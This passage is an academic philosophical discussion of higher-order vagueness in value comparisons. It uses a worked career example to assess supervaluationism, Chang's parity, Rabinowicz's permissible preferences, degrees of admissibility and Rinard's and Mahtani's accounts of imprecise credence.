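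Wright's view also gives supervaluationists less help than it seems to. If he is right, nobody has to supply a blurred edge for the zone of borderline careers. But he also denies that there is such a zone, in the sense of a category of careers with its own status. Supervaluationists give borderline careers such a status, because they hold that statements about these careers are true on some sharpenings and false on others. They can't use his diagnosis to defend their sharp edges without also explaining why the zone is real.

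Diana Raffman, in *Demoting Higher-Order Vagueness*, also thinks that philosophers have made too much of the phenomenon. She observes that speakers don't talk about borderline borderline cases, but this is evidence about a phrase more than about what people find unclear. Someone with no words for second-order vagueness can still wonder whether B(11.2) pays so well that the choice is no longer hard.

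Bolton reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. He rejects the traditional view that a vague word has borderline cases and no knowable sharp boundary. He proposes instead that if a word is vague, competent speakers considering a gradual series of cases will not necessarily agree about where to apply the word, where to deny it and where to give some other response.

If Bolton is right, a theory of vagueness doesn't need borderline cases of "borderline". But a crisp admissible set divides the secure careers into exactly three groups: those definitely better than S, those definitely worse, and the rest. His condition concerns the lack of any such agreed division, so his view doesn't support anyone who thinks the three groups are real.

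### How people judge hard comparisons

If vagueness depends partly on how speakers respond, we should be able to learn something about it from experiments. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) describe their study as the first empirical investigation of hard cases. They gave people both easy and hard comparisons. The choice between two equally appealing law firms is easy in their sense, because two extra days of holiday at one firm settle it. The choice between careers as a lawyer and an artist is hard if two extra days make no difference.

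They found that hard cases are real dilemmas for people, and that a significant majority violated transitivity in them. In the career case, such a person judges that the law career is neither better nor worse than the artistic one, with or without extra holidays, but also that the extra holidays make the law career better. This is good evidence that the judgements behind the small-improvement argument are common outside philosophy, but it doesn't show which theory explains them. Someone who thinks the law career may be better but can't tell would probably also say "neither", so an epistemicist can accept the result.

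Messerli and Reuter also tried to test incomparability directly. If law and art are strictly incomparable, they reason, nobody can choose law because it has become better than art. People who switch to law when it comes with enough extra holidays must be choosing the holidays, so those who care more about holidays should need fewer of them. If the careers are only roughly equal, the number of holidays people need should depend mainly on how rough their comparison is, and little on how much they care about holidays. Messerli and Reuter report that people do not treat the options in some hard cases as incomparable, and that rough equality or parity fits the results better.

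The test may not separate the theories so clearly. In the career example, B(8) needs just over 3 extra points of income to become definitely better than S. If a day's holiday is worth half a point to Steve and a quarter of a point to Sandra, Steve needs 7 days and Sandra needs 13. The careers are comparable at every weight here, yet the person who cares more about holidays needs fewer of them. So the absence of this pattern would be puzzling on this view too, unless large differences between people in the width of the hard zone hid the pattern.

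These questions are about which career is better and how much it takes to change someone's mind, so they test first-order vagueness. A person who says six days would be enough has given an exact figure, but it doesn't follow that their hard zone ends exactly at six, because they might have said five or seven if asked the next day.

### The boundary as part of the model

In *Weighing Lives*, Broome acknowledged higher-order vagueness but left it out of his theory for simplicity. Flanigan and Halstead object that a theorist could leave out ordinary borderline cases for the same reason. Simplifying is easier to defend if a theory of vagueness is meant as a model, which can be useful even where we know it is inaccurate.

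Michael Tye and Mark Sainsbury complained that set theory is almost useless for explaining vague language because its precision removes the vagueness. Cook (2002) replies in *Vagueness and mathematical precision* that a formal account of a language is a model of it, not a description. Some parts of the model represent features of the language, and others only make the model easier to work with. On this view, the weights 0.4 and 0.6 may be needed for the calculations without representing anything in the meaning of "better".

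Lyon's *Vague Credence* (2015) defends the same approach to degrees of belief. Someone who says they are 80% confident of rain usually can't explain why it is not 79% or 81%. Many theorists therefore represent the person's confidence by a set of probability functions, which gives a range such as 0.7 to 0.9. Lyon points out that people's confidence does not have exact ends either.

He thinks confidence often ought not to have exact limits either. If an urn holds 100 balls, about 30 black and the rest red or blue in an unknown proportion, the evidence sets no exact upper limit on how confident to be that a ball drawn at random is blue. He quotes David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain, which has no exact northernmost or southernmost point, though two latitudes represent its position much better than one.

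Lyon tested whether such ranges carry useful information. He recruited 350 people online and asked each 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release certain journalists by a given date. For each event they gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a single best guess. He combined the best guesses in two ways, once weighting everyone equally and once giving more weight to people with narrower ranges. Someone who answered 0.7 to 0.9 got a weight of 0.8, and someone who answered 0.4 to 0.9 got 0.5.

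Weighting by narrowness reduced the average error by about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2% to 5.8%. It improved the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a forecast, by 7.6%, with an interval from 4.2% to 11.1%. Lyon also tried replacing the best guess with the midpoint of each range, still weighted by narrowness, but this improved the two measures by only 2.6% and 4.8%. The pattern held across age and sex groups, and for the most accurate tenth of participants. This is one experiment with modest effects, and Lyon says others should repeat it.

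The results suggest that both the width of a range and the best guess within it represent something real about a person's evidence. The exact ends matter much less. Suppose the two people above had best guesses of 0.8 and 0.6, so that their weighted average is 0.723. If both ranges were 0.01 wider at each end, the average would be 0.724. Since moving the ends this much has so little effect on the average, it seems reasonable to dismiss their exact position.

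In *Modelling vagueness*, Keefe (2012) criticises theorists who defend a theory by calling its unwanted features artefacts of the model. Her main target is theories that give sentences numerical degrees of truth, but her objection applies to other theories too. If a theorist can keep every consequence that seems right and dismiss every one that seems wrong, no consequence can count against the theory. Theorists need a criterion for what to dismiss, and it should not depend on which results are unwanted.

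One possible criterion is that a feature is an artefact if it differs between models that fit our use of the word equally well. By this criterion, the number 11 is an artefact, because a range of weights from 0.39 to 0.61 fits our judgements about careers as well as 0.4 to 0.6 does, but puts the start of "definitely better than S" at about 11.4.

It is less clear that we can dismiss the existence of an exact point. Every model with a crisp set of weights has one, so changing the ends of the set won't remove it. We would have to include models in which it is vague which weights are admissible, and these can avoid a fixed boundary for "definitely better". But in every such model of a finite series, either a clear case at one end or one of the gap principles fails to be definite at some order. Since they all have one of these defects, this criterion doesn't let us dismiss the problem as an artefact.

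Another possible criterion is whether the theory relies on the feature. Lyon's weighted average barely uses the exact ends of the ranges, but supervaluationism relies heavily on the ends of the admissible set. It defines truth as truth on every admissible sharpening, so a weight at the edge counts as much as one in the middle. Admitting 0.61 as well as the weights up to 0.6 stops "B(11.2) is better than S" from being true. Because truth depends on the ends in this way, it is hard to call them artefacts.

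Even the first criterion is vague. It counts as real whatever holds in every model that fits well enough, which is the supervaluationist's own rule applied to models instead of sharpenings. B(12) is definitely better than S in every model whose weights stop below 0.625, and in no model whose weights go higher. So whether B(12) is really definitely better than S depends on whether a range that ends at 0.63 fits well enough, and "well enough" is as vague as "admissible".

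Someone who treats the theory as a model can answer that a model only has to be accurate enough for its purpose. Christensen's two latitudes are accurate enough for finding Lake Champlain, but not for deciding whether a marsh at its southern tip is part of it. Patrick Maher objected that some states of belief, such as our confidence that there is intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy, are too indeterminate for any range to represent accurately. The same may be true of some comparisons of value.

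On this view, the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are a good enough model for someone choosing between S and B(20), or between S and B(8). For someone choosing between S and B(11.2), the result depends on a part of the model that nobody believes, so they shouldn't rely on it. The point where such cases begin is again unclear, but a modeller doesn't have to specify it exactly, just as a mapmaker doesn't have to specify exactly how far from the shore a map becomes unreliable.

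## Parity and permissible preferences with vague limits

Supervaluationists usually treat B(8) as a borderline case of "better than S". Believers in incomparability or parity think instead that it is simply false that either career is better, and false that the two are equally good. On their view, vagueness arises only at the limits of the range of salaries where this holds, for instance around the salary at which the secure job starts to be better. Someone choosing between S and B(8) could then be sure that either choice is permissible. Only someone choosing between S and a career near a limit, like B(11.2), would face an unclear case.

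### Chang's case for parity

If the small-improvement argument works, neither S nor B(8) is better and they are not equally good. Chang adds a second argument in *The possibility of parity* to show that such items can be compared all the same. For the careers, it goes like this:

1. S is better than B(3), so the two are comparable.
2. A small pay rise can't make a career incomparable with S if it was comparable with S before.
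3. A series of small pay rises leads from B(3) to B(8), so B(8) is comparable with S.
4. By the small-improvement argument, B(8) is not better than S, worse than S, or equally good.
5. So B(8) and S stand in some fourth relation, which Chang calls parity.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Chang thinks it implausible that a trivial change in one respect could make two comparable things incomparable, and she objects that incomparability requires a point at which this happens. But applying step 2 repeatedly resembles the paradox of the bald man, and Elson has criticised the argument on this ground. If "comparable with S" is vague, a long series of harmless-looking steps does not prove the conclusion.

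Parity also seems to have an abrupt transition. If B(11) is on a par with S and B(11.1) is better than S, a trivial pay rise turns parity into betterness. Chang can answer that step 2 allows a small change to alter *how* two things compare, just as adding a gram to one of two equal parcels makes it heavier. But we can explain the change in the parcels, since any difference in weight ends their equality. Parity covers a wide range of salaries, and no fact about the two jobs explains why it should hold at 11 but not at 11.1.

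Chang could say instead that parity has vague limits. Her chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022) leaves room for this, although its main aim is to show that hard cases are not vague ones. She holds that we can settle a borderline case by stipulation, as in her example of Herbert and the coin toss, but not a hard one. A teacher who can't say which of two very different finger paintings is more beautiful may stipulate that Timmy's beats Tommy's, but the question of how the paintings compare remains open. Chang calls this "resolutional remainder". She accepts that vagueness arises where we have to draw a line among similar things. If we add perfume to excrement drop by drop, it will at some point stop smelling disgusting, and the exact point is arbitrary.

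The edge of parity doesn't fit clearly on either side of this distinction. B(11.1) and B(11.2) differ only in pay, so it seems we could draw a line between them arbitrarily. But each is very different from S, and whether B(11.2) is better than S is a substantive question about two jobs. If a stipulation could settle it, a person could make it true that they ought to take the secure job just by stipulating it. If a stipulation can't settle it, the edge isn't vague in the way "bald" is on Chang's account, and she would need to explain what else makes it blurry.

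### Permissible preferences

Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, gives parity a definition and then adds vagueness to it. He starts from the view that something is valuable if it is fitting to have a favourable attitude towards it. For comparisons, the relevant attitude is preference:

- x is *better* than y if one ought to prefer x to y.
- x and y are *equally good* if one ought to be indifferent between them.
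- x and y are *on a par* if one may prefer x to y and one may also prefer y to x.
- x and y are *incomparable* if one ought neither to prefer either nor to be indifferent.

He uses "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, not a judgement that one thing is better. If preferences were such judgements, nobody who knew that two things were on a par could properly prefer either of them. A person may also lack any such disposition, and if they have to choose, they will do so without having resolved the conflict between their reasons. He is unsure whether any things that have the relevant value are incomparable in his strict sense. Tragic dilemmas such as Sophie's choice between her children seem to him the most promising examples.

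The model collects all the permissible preference orderings into a class, K. One thing is better than another if every ordering in K ranks it higher, and two things are on a par if some ordering in K favours the first and another favours the second. Suppose that each weight on adventure from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a permissible ordering of the careers. The arithmetic is the same as when the weights were sharpenings, but "B(8) is better than S" is now false, rather than neither true nor false, because someone who puts the weight at 0.6 can permissibly prefer S.

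Not every pair fits one of the four definitions. One may prefer B(11) to S, or be indifferent at a weight of 0.6, but one may not prefer S. So B(11) is neither better than S, equally good, nor on a par with it. Rabinowicz suggests that in such cases one thing is at least as good as the other but neither better nor equally good. He lists fifteen possible relations, one for each way of permitting at least one of four attitudes (preferring x, preferring y, indifference and no disposition), though he doubts that all fifteen occur.

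Broome objects to what the model implies about sequences of choices. In the careers example, the counterpart of Sartre's student turns down B(9) to keep S, then gives up S for B(8) the next day. The first choice fits any weight above about 0.54 and the second any weight below 0.5, so each is permissible but no single weight fits both. Rabinowicz can reply that the person goes wrong because the two choices reveal circular preferences, since B(9) is better than B(8).

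Broome asks why circular preferences should be impermissible. Rabinowicz can't answer that "better" never runs in a circle, since he defines "better" in terms of permissible preferences. He can answer that a person with circular preferences will make trades that leave them worse off. But ending up with B(8) when one could have had B(9) is the same kind of bad result, so this hardly explains what was wrong with the choices that led there. In later work Rabinowicz treats a preference as a difference in how strongly a person favours two things, which makes circles impossible. But then the person who ends up with B(8) must have changed their mind overnight, and it is not obvious that this was impermissible.

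This seems a fair objection to using permissible preferences to explain the mistake. It is a weaker objection to the model as an account of value, because not everyone agrees that there was a mistake. Chang thinks that hard cases leave people open to losses of this kind, and she objects to the vagueness view because it rules out such losses.

### The neutral range

Rabinowicz tests his model on the neutral range, the levels of wellbeing at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. The idea goes back to Jan Narveson, who thought we should favour making existing people happy but be neutral about creating happy people. Very unhappy lives fall below the range, and on some versions very happy lives fall above it.

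His three worlds match Broome's worlds with and without Cain. *Without* is the original world, *Low* adds one person whose wellbeing is well inside the neutral range, and *High* adds the same person, somewhat happier, at the range's upper edge. The two additions can't both leave the world as good as before, because *High* is better than *Low*. So if both are neutral, the new worlds must be incommensurable with *Without*, which for Rabinowicz means neither better, worse, nor equally good.

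The trouble comes from the upper edge of the neutral range, since it would be strange if the range stopped at an exact level of wellbeing. If High is a borderline case, it is indeterminate whether High is better than Without. But, as with Cain, Without is determinately not better than High, since it is not better even than Low. This conflicts with what Rabinowicz calls the Symmetry of Indeterminacy, which is equivalent to the collapsing principle. It says that if it is indeterminate whether one thing is better than another, it is also indeterminate whether the second is better than the first. Someone who accepts it must give up either the vague upper edge or the claim that Low is determinately neutral. The lower edge raises the same difficulty, since it is vague which lives are worth living.

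Rabinowicz rejects the principle. He is convinced by Carlson's case of Alf and Beth, philosophers who differ only in rhetorical skill, but sees that it doesn't quite match the case he needs. Alf is determinately either better than Beth or equally good, whereas High is either better than Without or incommensurable with it. He replies that High is itself an example of the right kind, because the extra person's happiness determinately doesn't make the world worse, and it is indeterminate whether it makes the world better.

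This alone would not persuade Broome, who doubts that there is a neutral range at all, but it helps defend Rabinowicz's view. Once the collapsing principle has failed for Alf and Beth, a critic needs a reason to think that it holds for High and Without. The weaker collapsing principle, which allows for ties, would provide one, since it fits Alf and Beth but rules out High. However, Broome now sees no reason to accept the weaker principle, so his 1997 argument gives him little to use against Rabinowicz.

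### A class of orderings with vague limits

Rabinowicz lets K, the class of permissible preference orderings, be vague, so that some orderings are neither determinately permissible nor determinately impermissible. Each sharpening is then a class of orderings, rather than a single ordering, that makes precise which preferences are permissible.

Every permissible ordering must rank High above Low. If we leave out orderings with gaps, only five orderings of the three worlds do this. The table gives two sharpenings of K, one that admits three of these orderings and one that admits all five.

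| Ordering, best to worst | In the narrow class | In the wide class |
|---|---|---|
| High, Without, Low | yes | yes |
| High, Low, Without | yes | yes |
| High, then Low and Without level | yes | yes |
| High and Without level, then Low | no | yes |
| Without, High, Low | no | yes |

On the narrow class, every permissible ordering puts High above Without, so High is better. On the wide class, one may also prefer Without to High, so the two are on a par. If both classes are admissible, it is indeterminate whether High is better than Without. Low and Without are on a par on both classes, because the first two orderings disagree about them. So parity is determinate in the middle of the range and there is vagueness at its edge, a combination Broome thought impossible.

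Rabinowicz also considers adding vagueness by keeping K precise and letting some of the permissible preferences themselves be vague. Someone might be permitted to be in a state where it is indeterminate whether they prefer High to Without. He argues that this would only add to the list of possible value relations. Claims about which preferences are permissible, and about what is better, would still be precise.

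The model now has two layers of sets. Rabinowicz writes Σ for the set of all admissible sharpenings of K, each of which is a class of orderings. "High is better than Without" is determinately true if, in every class in Σ, every ordering ranks High above Without. Fine also used collections of ranges, but only to describe vagueness about what is definite. Rabinowicz needs them to describe ordinary vagueness, because he already uses a class of orderings to define "better".

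He does not discuss where Σ ends. To see why it matters, suppose that the permissible weights on adventure are centred on 0.5 and that it is vague how far they extend. The narrowest admissible range is 0.45 to 0.55, the widest is 0.35 to 0.65, and every range in between is admissible too. The careers then fall into five zones (ignoring ties at the limits):

| Income score of the secure career | Compared with S |
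|---|---|
| above about 13.1 | definitely better |
| about 9.3 to 13.1 | borderline between better and on a par |
| about 6.9 to 9.3 | definitely on a par |
| about 5.2 to 6.9 | borderline between on a par and worse |
| below about 5.2 | definitely worse |

When K was precisely the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, there were two exact limits, at 6 and 11. Making K vague blurs both, but creates four new exact limits. The widest range in Σ fixes where "definitely better" starts, and the narrowest fixes where "definitely on a par" stops. So Rabinowicz needs to explain why 0.65 is the last weight that might be permissible and why 0.55 is the last that certainly is. If Σ is vague as well, we need a set of candidates for Σ, and in the simplest version each of the four limits becomes a band with two exact ends.

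These problems aren't specific to parity. Rabinowicz could treat "permissible" as Keefe treats "admissible", and state his theory in vague terms. The arguments that a sharp boundary returns at higher orders would apply to him too, since they need only a series of small steps and a word for "definitely". Parity doesn't help him answer them. It moves S and B(8) out of the vague zone but leaves B(11.2) with the same problem as before.

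### Constantinescu's defence of the vagueness view

Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, defends Broome's claim that hard comparisons are borderline cases. He imagines adding two mildly insightful lines to a novel by David Lodge and finds it unclear whether the book would be better. He then imagines a series of novelists, from one much worse than Lodge to one much better, each slightly more insightful than the last. No novelist in the series seems to be the first who is better than Lodge, so "better novelist than Lodge" behaves like "bald".

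Chang objects that a coin toss can settle whether Herbert is bald but not a hard comparison. Constantinescu replies that the difference lies in the stakes. If a murderous boss were going to kill everyone sorted as bald, tossing a coin over Herbert would be outrageous, but it would still be vague whether he is bald. British tax authorities went to court in 1991 over whether Jaffa Cakes are cakes or biscuits, because chocolate-covered biscuits were taxed and cakes were not. The money at stake didn't make the question any less vague. Chang's finger paintings are a good reply to this, since almost nothing depends on which is more beautiful. But they don't answer Constantinescu's further point that if two things are on a par, it should also be acceptable to toss a coin between them, so the objection would count against parity as well.

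He also considers the five-zone picture, but rejects it because he accepts Broome's argument from the collapsing principle. He therefore has to defend the principle against Carlson's example. He argues that the only reason it is unclear whether Alf is a better philosopher than Beth is that it is unclear what makes someone a good philosopher, so the vagueness is not really about comparison.

Constantinescu (2016), in *Vague Comparisons*, turns this into a test. Suppose we drew an exact line between the things that are F and the things that are not, and fixed exactly which things we were comparing. If it is still indeterminate whether one is more F than the other, the vagueness is genuinely comparative, and the collapsing principle applies only in that case. His example is Cee, who scores 97 on a numerical test and 52 on a verbal one, and Dee, who scores 75 on both. If we stipulated that anyone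 with at least 51 on each test is intelligent, both would be intelligent, but it would be just as unclear which of them is more intelligent. He traces this kind of vagueness mainly to words that combine several dimensions with no common scale.

The test doesn't seem to give the result he wants for Alf and Beth. We could draw an exact line between good and not good philosophers that puts both of them well above it, and this would not tell us whether rhetorical skill makes Alf better. To remove the vagueness, we would also have to stipulate which qualities count. If the test allows this, Carlson's example is harmless, but Rabinowicz's is too, because stipulating which levels of wellbeing count in favour of a world would settle whether High is better than Without. The restricted principle could then no longer rule out a neutral range with vague edges.

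The restricted principle does not rule out vague edges for parity between careers, even though it is clear there that adventure and income both count and unclear only how much. B(11) was a counterexample of that kind, and no stipulation about which careers are good would remove its tie with S at 0.6.

Constantinescu also argues that "on a par" is a misleading description of people as different as Cee and Dee, because it suggests that they are similar. That may be a good objection to "roughly equal", but it does not apply to Rabinowicz's definition, on which being on a par means only that one may prefer either.

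The vagueness view is simpler in one way, since it needs only one set with limits. But Constantinescu rejects a zone of incomparability with exact ends because he thinks evaluative words have no sharp boundaries, and he doesn't explain how the borderline zone ends. In his series of novelists, if two insightful lines can't turn a novelist who is not better than Lodge into one who is, it is hard to see how they could turn a borderline case into a definite one.

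Parity requires an extra set, but it gives the definite answer that someone choosing between S and B(8) may take either job. On Broome's account, neither choice is definitely permissible, because on some sharpenings the other job is better.

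## Degrees of admissibility, and the claim that no full classification is possible

On both the vagueness view and the parity view, how B(11.2) compares with S depends on a set of weights. Each weight is either in the set or not, so the set has exact limits. A natural remedy is to let admissibility come in degrees. In the career example, a weight of 0.5 on adventure would be fully admissible, 0.62 somewhat admissible, and 0.95 not admissible at all. "Definitely better" might then fade gradually instead of stopping at an exact salary.

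### Grading the sharpenings

The simplest version gives each sharpening a share, with the shares adding up to 1. The degree to which one career is better than another is the total share of the sharpenings that rank it higher. Suppose the weights from 0.3 to 0.7 have equal shares. B(y) is better than S at every weight below (y − 2)/(y + 4), so the degree to which B(y) is better than S is the fraction of the range from 0.3 to 0.7 that lies below that number.

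| Income score y | B(y) is better than S at weights below | Degree to which B(y) is better than S |
|---|---|---|
| about 4.57 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 11.2 | about 0.605 | about 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 1 |

There is no longer a boundary at 11. B(11) and B(11.2) are better than S to nearly the same degree, which seems right for two jobs that differ so little. But there is still an exact boundary at 16, where degree 1 begins. B(15.9) is better than S only to degree 0.996. This boundary comes from the decision to stop the shares at 0.7, just as the boundary at 11 came from the decision to stop the admissible weights at 0.6.

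We could avoid this by spreading the shares over all the weights between 0 and 1. Suppose they rise linearly from zero at weight 0 to a peak at 0.5, then fall linearly to zero at weight 1. Then no secure career is better than S to degree 1, because every one of them loses to S at weights close enough to 1. Even B(1000) is better than S only to degree 0.9999 or so. We could count 0.95 as close enough to true, but then "better than S" becomes true at an income score of about 34. With a threshold of 0.96, it becomes true at about 38, and it is hard to see what could make one threshold correct and the other not.

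Equal shares are also less neutral than they look, because the degrees depend on how we describe the sharpenings. We can describe each one by its exchange rate, w/(1 − w), the number of points of income that one point of adventure is worth. The weights from 0.3 to 0.7 correspond to rates from 3/7 to 7/3. If we give equal shares to the rates instead of the weights, B(8) is better than S to degree 0.3, not 0.5.

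Another version gives each weight its own degree of admissibility, without shares. Suppose the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are fully admissible, and admissibility falls linearly to 0 at 0.3 and 0.7. The degree to which B(y) is definitely better than S is then 1 minus the admissibility of the most admissible weight at which B(y) is not better than S. This degree is 0 for B(11), about 0.5 for B(13.1) and 1 for B(16). A slope replaces the old boundary at 11, but it starts and ends at exact points.

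Susanna Rinard's *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (2013) makes this objection to a similar proposal about belief, on which probability functions belong to a person's set to different degrees. Rinard asks for the lowest probability that any function with a degree above 0 gives to the proposition in question, and thinks there is no good answer.

Someone might also want to use the shares to choose a career, by averaging each career's totals over the sharpenings. This would remove the borderline cases, so a grading meant to preserve hard cases needs some other use. With equal shares from 0.3 to 0.7, the average weight is 0.5, so B(y) has the higher average whenever y is above 8, and only B(8) ties with S. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) makes the same point about belief. If we average a set of probability functions into one and act on it, incomparability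 disappears.

### Fuzzy betterness

Economists have mostly used fuzzy set theory to grade betterness. In this theory, a thing can belong to a set to any degree between 0 and 1. Piggins and Salles (2007), in *Instances of Indeterminacy*, survey this work and compare it with supervaluationism, which economists have seldom applied. In their example, a university department is choosing between two candidates, one better at research and the other at teaching. A member of the department may feel that each candidate is better than the other to some extent. Fuzzy theory represents each feeling directly with a number.

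Problems arise when we combine statements. In standard fuzzy logic, an "and" statement is as true as the less true of its parts, and an "or" statement is as true as the truer one. In the table, "B(8) is better than S" and "S is better than B(8)" are both true to degree 0.5, so fuzzy logic makes it half true that each career is better than the other. If we add up shares instead, that statement has degree 0, because no weight ranks each career above the other. This is a numerical version of Fine's point about the blob that is pink and red.

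Piggins and Salles give a partial reply, which they credit to Alan Weir, that someone who denies that every statement is true or false has no obvious reason to insist that "this person is poor or not poor" is completely true. The reply seems less convincing for the two careers, since the meaning of "better" rules out each being better than the other. So if betterness comes in degrees, the share of sharpenings on which a comparison is true represents its degree more faithfully than fuzzy logic does.

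Numerical degrees also conflict with Broome's general collapsing principle, which would shrink the borderline zone to B(8) alone. Like Broome, Piggins and Salles suggest allowing some degrees to be incomparable. They adapt this from J. A. Goguen, who replaced the numbers from 0 to 1 with other ordered degrees, which can even be phrases such as "a little", "very much" and "definitely". Now that Broome no longer treats his principle as a general truth, there is less reason to give up the numbers. But changing the degrees doesn't remove the boundary, because there is still a highest degree, which each career either has or lacks.

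### Rinard's argument

Rinard (2017), writing about belief in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, argues that every theory of this kind has the same fault. Like Lyon, she objects that a set of probability functions gives a person's confidence a range with exact endpoints. In her example, you have some confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow, and it seems arbitrary whether the range stops at 0.0001, 0.00009 or 0.000121.

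Rinard connects this to vagueness by comparing the clover with coins of known bias. You are clearly more confident that a coin with a 0.9 chance of heads will land heads than that you will find the clover, and clearly not more confident about a coin that can't land heads. In between, there seems to be no exact bias at which "more confident of this coin than of the clover" begins to apply. The clover corresponds to S, and the coins to the secure careers in order of pay.

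She then goes through the ways of avoiding a sharp line:

- Supervaluationists add a category of indeterminate coins, but there is then a line between these and the coins for which the statement is determinately true.
- Others hold, as Chang does about value, that for some coins you are neither more confident, nor less, nor equally confident. This leaves a line between the coins you are more confident of and the rest.
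- An infinite hierarchy of borderline cases leaves a line between the coins that are not borderline at any level and those that are.
- Degrees of truth leave a line between degree 1 and everything below it.

In each case, the line separates the coins for which the statement is as true as the theory allows from all the others. Adding categories in the middle does not remove this line, because it is the boundary of the top category.

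Rinard concludes that anyone who wants to avoid such lines must accept a principle she calls Insurmountable Unclassifiability. She states it for the coins but says it generalises to any vague predicate. In the case of the careers, a career is "top" if it is as true as possible that it is better than S. The principle says that it is impossible to sort every secure career correctly into any number of categories if one contains only top careers and the others contain only careers that are not top. Many careers are still classifiable. B(1000) is presumably top, and B(3) is not. Rinard insists that the principle is not about human limits, since by "classifiable as top" she means no more than "top".

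Rinard argues that no career can be a borderline case of "top", which would block one way of avoiding the principle. If a career were only borderline top, the claim that it was top would not be as true as possible, because the career could have been definitely top. It would therefore definitely not be top. She compares this with Broome's argument for his collapsing principle. The step from "borderline top" to "not top" is open to question. Supervaluationists do not accept that a man who is borderline bald is not bald, and if "as true as possible" is vague, they can treat its borderline cases the same way.

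One might instead look for a sharp line between the careers that are classifiable and those that are not. Rinard argues that this is impossible too:

1. Suppose every career is either classifiable or unclassifiable.
2. Put all the careers that are classifiable as top into group one, and all the others into group two.
3. The classifiable careers in group two are not top.
4. The unclassifiable careers in group two are not top either, because if they were, they would be in group one.
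5. Every career is now either top or not top, which the principle says is impossible.

Step 4 also implies that no particular career can be unclassifiable, because an unclassifiable career would not be top, and that would classify it. Yet it is not the case that all careers are classifiable. Rinard accepts that holding both claims requires a non-classical logic without the law of excluded middle, which she doesn't develop. She presents the principle as something a good theory of vagueness should yield.

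The problem is worse for a finite series. Suppose there are just two careers, and the principle is that they are not both classifiable. If career 1 were top, it would be classifiable, so career 2 could not be. Career 2 would then not be top, since being top would make it classifiable. But that classifies career 2, a contradiction, so career 1 is not top. This classifies career 1, and the same reasoning then shows that career 2 is not top. Both careers are therefore classifiable, which contradicts the principle.

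Longer finite series take more steps but give the same result, and the argument uses only reductio, not excluded middle. The argument does not apply to the coins because there are infinitely many of them. But Rinard herself extends the principle to heaps of beans and applies it to finite series. So she needs a "not" that does not obey reductio, as Fine did in 2017, and Ditter's objection to Fine applies to her too.

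Only someone who rejects every one of these lines has to accept the principle. Epistemicists do not reject them all, and they can keep classical logic.

### Partial descriptions

If the principle is true, we need a way of describing beliefs that does not classify everything. Rinard proposes using the same intervals but reading less into them. On her view, the interval from 0 to 0.5 accurately describes your confidence about the clover if you are less confident of it than of anything to which you give a probability above 0.5. It implies nothing about the numbers inside the interval. The interval from 0 to 0.7 is then also accurate, but less specific. The exact endpoints are not a problem, because nobody claims that either interval is the only correct one.

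The same reading works for the careers. "The weights run from 0.3 to 0.7" would mean only that whatever holds at all those weights is true. It implies that B(20) is better than S, but nothing about B(14). "The weights run from 0.35 to 0.65" can also be accurate, and it is more specific because it also implies that B(14) is better than S.

Every probability function in a set implies that you have some exact level of confidence, though the functions disagree about what it is. Rinard therefore has to make one exception, for claims that something exists when the functions do not agree on any example of it. In the career example, the exception covers the claim that there is an income score at which the secure careers start to beat S. Supervaluationists have to call that claim true, but Rinard does not.

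Rinard argues that no accurate range is the most specific. If the weights from 0.35 to 0.65 were the most specific accurate range, there would be an exact salary, with a score of about 13.1, above which the secure careers were top and below which they were not. There is therefore no complete description of a person's confidence, only partial ones, some more specific than others.

Critics may reply that we could find the limit by asking. Suppose someone goes through ever narrower ranges and says for each whether it is accurate. At some point they must stop saying "yes". Rinard answers that this yields a sharp line only if we assume four things together:

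- Whenever the answer is "yes", the speaker knows it.
- Whenever they know it, they say "yes".
- They say "yes" only when they know it.
- There is always a fact about whether they said "yes".

Each assumption is harmless alone, but together they imply that every range is either accurate or not, which the principle denies. The fourth assumption could be denied if a speaker let the sound of "yes" change gradually into "no", or held up cards that run from red to orange after stipulating that a red card means "yes". It is harder to deny if the speaker has to press a button. But they might then stop pressing while it was still unsettled whether the answer was "yes", and Rinard allows for a non-committal response of this kind.

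For a supervaluationist, the set of sharpenings explains why a statement is true. Rinard's reading gives up that explanation, because a range only describes truths that hold for some other reason. It can't explain why B(20) is better than S. But supervaluationists need exact limits, or a vague account of them, only because their set has to explain why statements are true. Rinard's ranges don't have to, so we can choose them as cautiously as we like.

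### Vague words instead of larger sets

In *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence*, Anna Mahtani argues that "credence", the technical term for a degree of belief, is simply a vague word, so belief doesn't need a new framework. She compares it with "resting heart rate". Your heart would beat at slightly different rates depending on how you rested, so your resting heart rate is vague, though it is certainly above 20 beats per minute. On each admissible sharpening, a person has one exact credence in each proposition. "Every rational person has an exact credence" is therefore true on all sharpenings, but no particular number is their credence on all of them.

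Mahtani argues that supervaluationism handles higher-order vagueness better than sets of probability functions do. Those who use sets rejected the single function because nothing could make one number correct. But nothing could make one set correct either, so by the same reasoning they should replace the set with a set of sets, then replace that, and so on, rejecting every account in the series. A supervaluationist can say, as Keefe does, that "admissible sharpening" is vague, and can explain its vagueness in a further language that is also vague. The original account remains true, because its vagueness is not a reason to reject it.

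Her criticism is fair if the set is meant to describe a person's confidence exactly. It has less force if the set is a model, or if we read it in Rinard's way, since the description is then only partial and doesn't have to be replaced. Those who use sets could also say that it is vague which functions belong to the set. Mahtani thinks this makes the theory needlessly complicated, because it then has one account for the original problem and another for the higher-order one. Rabinowicz has two such accounts for value, but he has a separate reason for the first, since he wants it to be definitely permissible to prefer either S or B(8).

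Rinard's objection to infinite hierarchies may also apply to Mahtani's series of vague languages. The careers that count as better than S in every language in the series would seem to have a sharp limit. Mahtani notes that "true on every sharpening" need not mean the same in each language, so a defender could say that no language in the series has a phrase for "true at every level". This reply avoids the sharp limit, but the phrase seems easy enough to understand.

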